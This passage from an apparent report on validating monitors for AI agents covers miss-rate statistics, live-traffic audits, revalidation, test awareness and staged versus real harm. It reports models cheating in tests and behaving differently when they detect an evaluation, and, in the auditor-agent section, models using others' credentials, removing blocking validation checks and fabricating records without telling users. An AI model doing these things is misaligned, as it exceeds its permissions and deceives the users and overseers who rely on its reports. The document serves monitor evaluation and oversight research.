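The limit is about 4.9% for 60 cases and about 1% for 300. A few misses raise it considerably.

| Misses in the test | Upper limit with 60 cases | Upper limit with 300 cases |
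|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

A developer who tests a monitor on 60 cases can claim a miss rate below 5% only if it misses none of them. With 300 cases, the developer can still make that claim after several misses. These numbers are for one type of harm, so a developer worried about data theft, sabotage and deleted files needs 60 or 300 cases of each.

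The interval formula in most introductory textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), doesn't work for a test with no misses. The estimated miss rate p̂ is then 0, so the interval has zero width whether the test had 6 cases or 6,000. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this kind of approximation for its sample sizes, and warns that the intervals may be too narrow when violations are extremely rare or the scanner is extremely precise.

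The limits in the table also assume independent cases, and test sets often contain many variations on a few scenarios. If k cases share a scenario and the correlation between their results is ρ, then roughly:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Writing new scenarios is much more useful than varying old ones, because results from the same scenario are correlated. If 300 cases come from ten scenarios of 30 each, and the correlation within each scenario is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. The upper limit on the miss rate after no observed misses is then about 14%, compared with 1% for 300 independent cases. If the 300 cases came from 100 scenarios with the same correlation, the effective sample size would be 150 and the limit about 2%.

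An interval also does not cover everything that might change the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested whether eight monitors could find the first false step in a piece of reasoning. Its intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The researchers selected the monitors themselves, so the intervals do not show how another monitor would perform.

### Auditing live traffic

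On live traffic, the false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate. If the monitor raises about 10,000 alarms in a million tasks and harmful tasks are rare, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, and nobody has to label any tasks to calculate it. Measuring the miss rate requires people to examine a random sample of the tasks that raised no alarm.

Threshold A leaves about one harmful task in every 50,000 unflagged ones, so an audit needs about 150,000 unflagged tasks to expect three. If the auditors find none, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 50,000. If they find exactly three, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 242,000 to 1 in 17,000, which means between 4 and 58 misses among all the unflagged tasks. If investigators have also confirmed 80 genuine alarms, the monitor's TPR on real traffic is between 58% and 95%. This range is wide for so much work, but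 it is based on real cases rather than staged ones.

At five minutes per task, the audit would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years of work for one person. OpenAI's random 5% check would cover as many tasks once its probes had cleared three million, although an AI reviewer reads the sample first. Using an AI reviewer makes an audit of this size practical, but if the reviewer tends to miss the same cases as the monitor, the estimated miss rate will be too low.

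The developer can also sample some tasks more heavily than others. Suppose half of the 20 missed tasks have scores just below the threshold, among the top 1% of unflagged tasks. Reviewing all 9,900 tasks in that group would find about ten harmful ones with a fifteenth of the work of the full audit. The other ten would be spread over about 980,000 tasks with low scores, so the developer has to sample those as well and count each harmful task found there as representing many. Tasks that the monitor scored low because of an agent's excuse are likely to be in this larger group.

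The developer should also test the response on live traffic, by inserting known harmful cases and recording whether staff stop each one in time. If staff stop all 60 cases in such drills, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of their failing to stop a similar case is below 4.9%.

### When the result expires

A validation result should list the changes that would invalidate it. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which studies monitors that decide when to restart an agent, warns that its statistical guarantee does not carry over to arbitrary changes in the tasks, the prompt, the software around the model, the provider or the action taken after an alarm. Any such list should also include a change of model. Help Net Security notes that the monitor's rules will still be based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

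The result also needs an end date, because the mix of users and tasks can change without announcement. Taylor and colleagues found that several properties that support monitoring were weakening faster than they had expected, so a short period seems wise, perhaps no longer than the time between model releases.

A retest can be smaller than the original study if it only has to detect a large decline. Suppose a monitor used to catch 95% of harmful cases, and the developer withdraws approval after seven or more misses in 60 new cases. If the true rate has fallen to 80%, this rule detects the decline about 97% of the time. If nothing has changed, the developer withdraws approval by mistake about 3% of the time. But the rule would fail to detect a fall to 90%, which doubles the miss rate, about 61% of the time. Detecting that reliably takes several hundred cases. The monitor's threshold needs a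 separate check on stored harmless prompts after each update.

### Which decisions survive a fiftyfold range

Suppose a developer has done all this and concludes that the base rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the miss rate between 5% and 25%. Over a million tasks, the expected number of missed events is then between:

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.5

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.25 = 25

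The upper figure is fifty times the lower one. If the developer has 95% confidence in each of the two ranges, it can have at least 90% confidence in the combined range. The base rate contributes a factor of ten to the uncertainty and the miss rate a factor of five, so another test of the monitor on staged cases is probably not the best way to narrow the combined range. Even if the developer narrowed the miss rate to between 10% and 15%, the combined range would still run from 1 to 15.

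Suppose that letting the agent work without approval is worth $100,000 per million tasks, after subtracting the cost of monitoring and false alarms, and that every alarm leads to an effective response.

| Average cost of a missed event | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 to $25,000 | Go ahead |
| $50,000 | $25,000 to $1.25 million | The range doesn't settle it |
| $1 million | $500,000 to $25 million | Keep requiring approval |

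The developer should go ahead if a missed event costs less than $4,000 on average, because even 25 of them would cost less than the benefit. It should keep requiring approval if a missed event costs more than $200,000. Between these two figures, the decision depends on the actual number of missed events, so the developer needs better data or a cautious rule. In many routine uses of coding agents, a missed event may well cost less than $4,000, in which case a rough estimate is enough.

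Some choices between monitors also don't depend on the base rate. For example, a monitor that misses half as many harmful tasks as another is the better choice if both have the same false-alarm rate and price. The choice between thresholds A and B is more sensitive to the base rate, because the break-even cost of a harmful task varies from about $4,500 to $45,000 across this range of base rates.

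An expected number of 0.5 missed events is too high for a developer that can't tolerate any, because it still means about a 39% chance of at least one.

### Tests that models recognise

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, checked this for six OpenAI models. They measured how often each model respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex. All six did so less often in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

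This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them. The models wrote that they suspected a test in most test runs, but in fewer than a quarter of the Codex episodes. Suspicion alone doesn't seem to have caused the difference, because telling the models that they were in an evaluation produced no significant change. But they did much better when the researchers told them the evaluation's correct aim, and much worse when the researchers named a wrong one.

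The models' own guesses about the test showed the same pattern. Models respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for a planted instruction.

The comparison is limited because the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately and studied six models from one company. But the size of the gap matters for a risk estimate. If a model respects warnings in 50% of test runs and 80% of comparable real cases, the test overstates its violation rate by a factor of 2.5. The test may still be useful for comparing models, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in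 real use.

A developer can't simply correct for the gap, because it may be reversed in another model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of knowing about the test from the effect of knowing its aim.

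Researchers can't fully adjust for test awareness they don't detect. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Building tests from real work is a partial solution. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes using the new model to replay de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. For agents, however, OpenAI has to simulate tool responses, and a capable model can notice inconsistencies in them.

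Evaluation awareness can also distort a monitor's true positive rate, if the monitor fails to flag misbehavior because the agent said it suspected a test. Researchers can check for this by calculating the rate separately for runs where the agent mentions a test and runs where it doesn't. If the two rates differ widely, the rate for runs without a mention is probably the better guide to real traffic, though those runs still include agents that suspected a test without writing it down.

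### Staged harm and real harm

Researchers will have staged most of the harmful cases in a validation study, because real ones are rare. When a model follows an instruction to sabotage a project, its reasoning may mention the instruction, which makes the sabotage easier for a monitor to detect. There is no such instruction to mention when a model drifts into a violation while trying to finish its work, and the model may honestly describe its actions as reasonable.

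The choice of staged cases can matter more than anything in the sample-size table. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the researchers chose the test cases. The interval around any one of these rates would not have shown this variation, because it accounts only for chance in drawing cases from a single source. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that staged cases represent real harm.

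Until someone solves this problem, a developer can commission several sets of test cases from people who work independently, and report the miss rate for each. For a risk decision, the highest miss rate from a plausible set is safer to use than the average. The developer should also run the monitor on any real incidents. If it catches 95% of staged cases but only 12 of 21 real ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the staged rate shouldn't go into a risk estimate.

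OpenAI also uses auditor agents that vary the task and environment to find situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such cases may be closer to natural misbehaviour, but they can't provide a base rate because the auditors deliberately look for failures.

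### Harms too rare to count

A critic could accept all of this but object that it misses the harms that matter most. Nobody has 300 examples of an AI system causing a catastrophe, and a new kind of attack is by definition absent from the test set. OpenAI acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. On this view, careful statistics about leaked files and skipped checks could even make things worse by making people confident about events the statistics don't cover.

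For some harms, a developer can limit the possible loss without relying on the monitor. If an agent can't spend more than $500 per task without approval, and one task in 10,000 is harmful, unauthorised spending over a million tasks costs at most $50,000 even if the monitor misses every case. This bound holds only if the spending limit works and the base rate is accurate. It also doesn't work for harms with no natural ceiling, such as the release of dangerous information.

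Researchers can also study precursors, milder and more common events that share a cause with the severe ones. In the AISI tests that The Decoder describes, the five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, cheating in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. That is precise enough to show whether a new training method has halved cheating. These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor that labelled the runs may have missed some cases.

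The step from a precursor to a severe harm is much weaker:

rate of severe harm = rate of the precursor × chance that it escalates

AISI measured the rate of precursors quite well, but nobody has measured the chance that a precursor escalates. If that chance could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the product of the two is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, however precisely researchers count the precursors. A falling precursor rate still means lower risk as long as the chance of escalation doesn't rise, but it may well rise as models become more capable.

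The developer can also compare its options without estimating the absolute risk. Suppose two monitors judge the same 100 violations and disagree on 20, of which the first catches 16 and the second catches 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The developer can then choose the first monitor without knowing the base rate or severity of violations, provided its false-alarm rate is no higher, but it can't conclude that this monitor is good enough.

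The objection therefore applies to any claim to have measured the probability of a catastrophe. Developers should still measure how often a monitor misses ordinary violations, because a monitor that misses many of those is unlikely to do better against an agent trying to evade it.

### Gaps in the standards

Developers have no accepted standard for carrying out these steps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent". The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It covers monitoring for everything from service failures to effects on society, so deceptive agents are only a small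 part of it.

Several of the gaps affect specific steps in a validation study. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, summarises the report's finding that organisations often lack reliable ground truth at scale, so they have no labels to test a monitor against. They also have no agreed definition of an incident, so two companies could count the same event differently. Without a standard method for detecting drift in a system's behaviour, they can't easily tell when an old result no longer holds. Rao and colleagues list identifying deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem, and treat how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions. ExecutiveGov adds that organisations have few ways to share information about incidents, which makes it harder to collect the real cases a test needs.

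Gauci points out that the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after deployment and use it to manage risk. But no standard yet specifies how to measure a monitor's miss rate, so a provider could meet this requirement without anyone having measured it.
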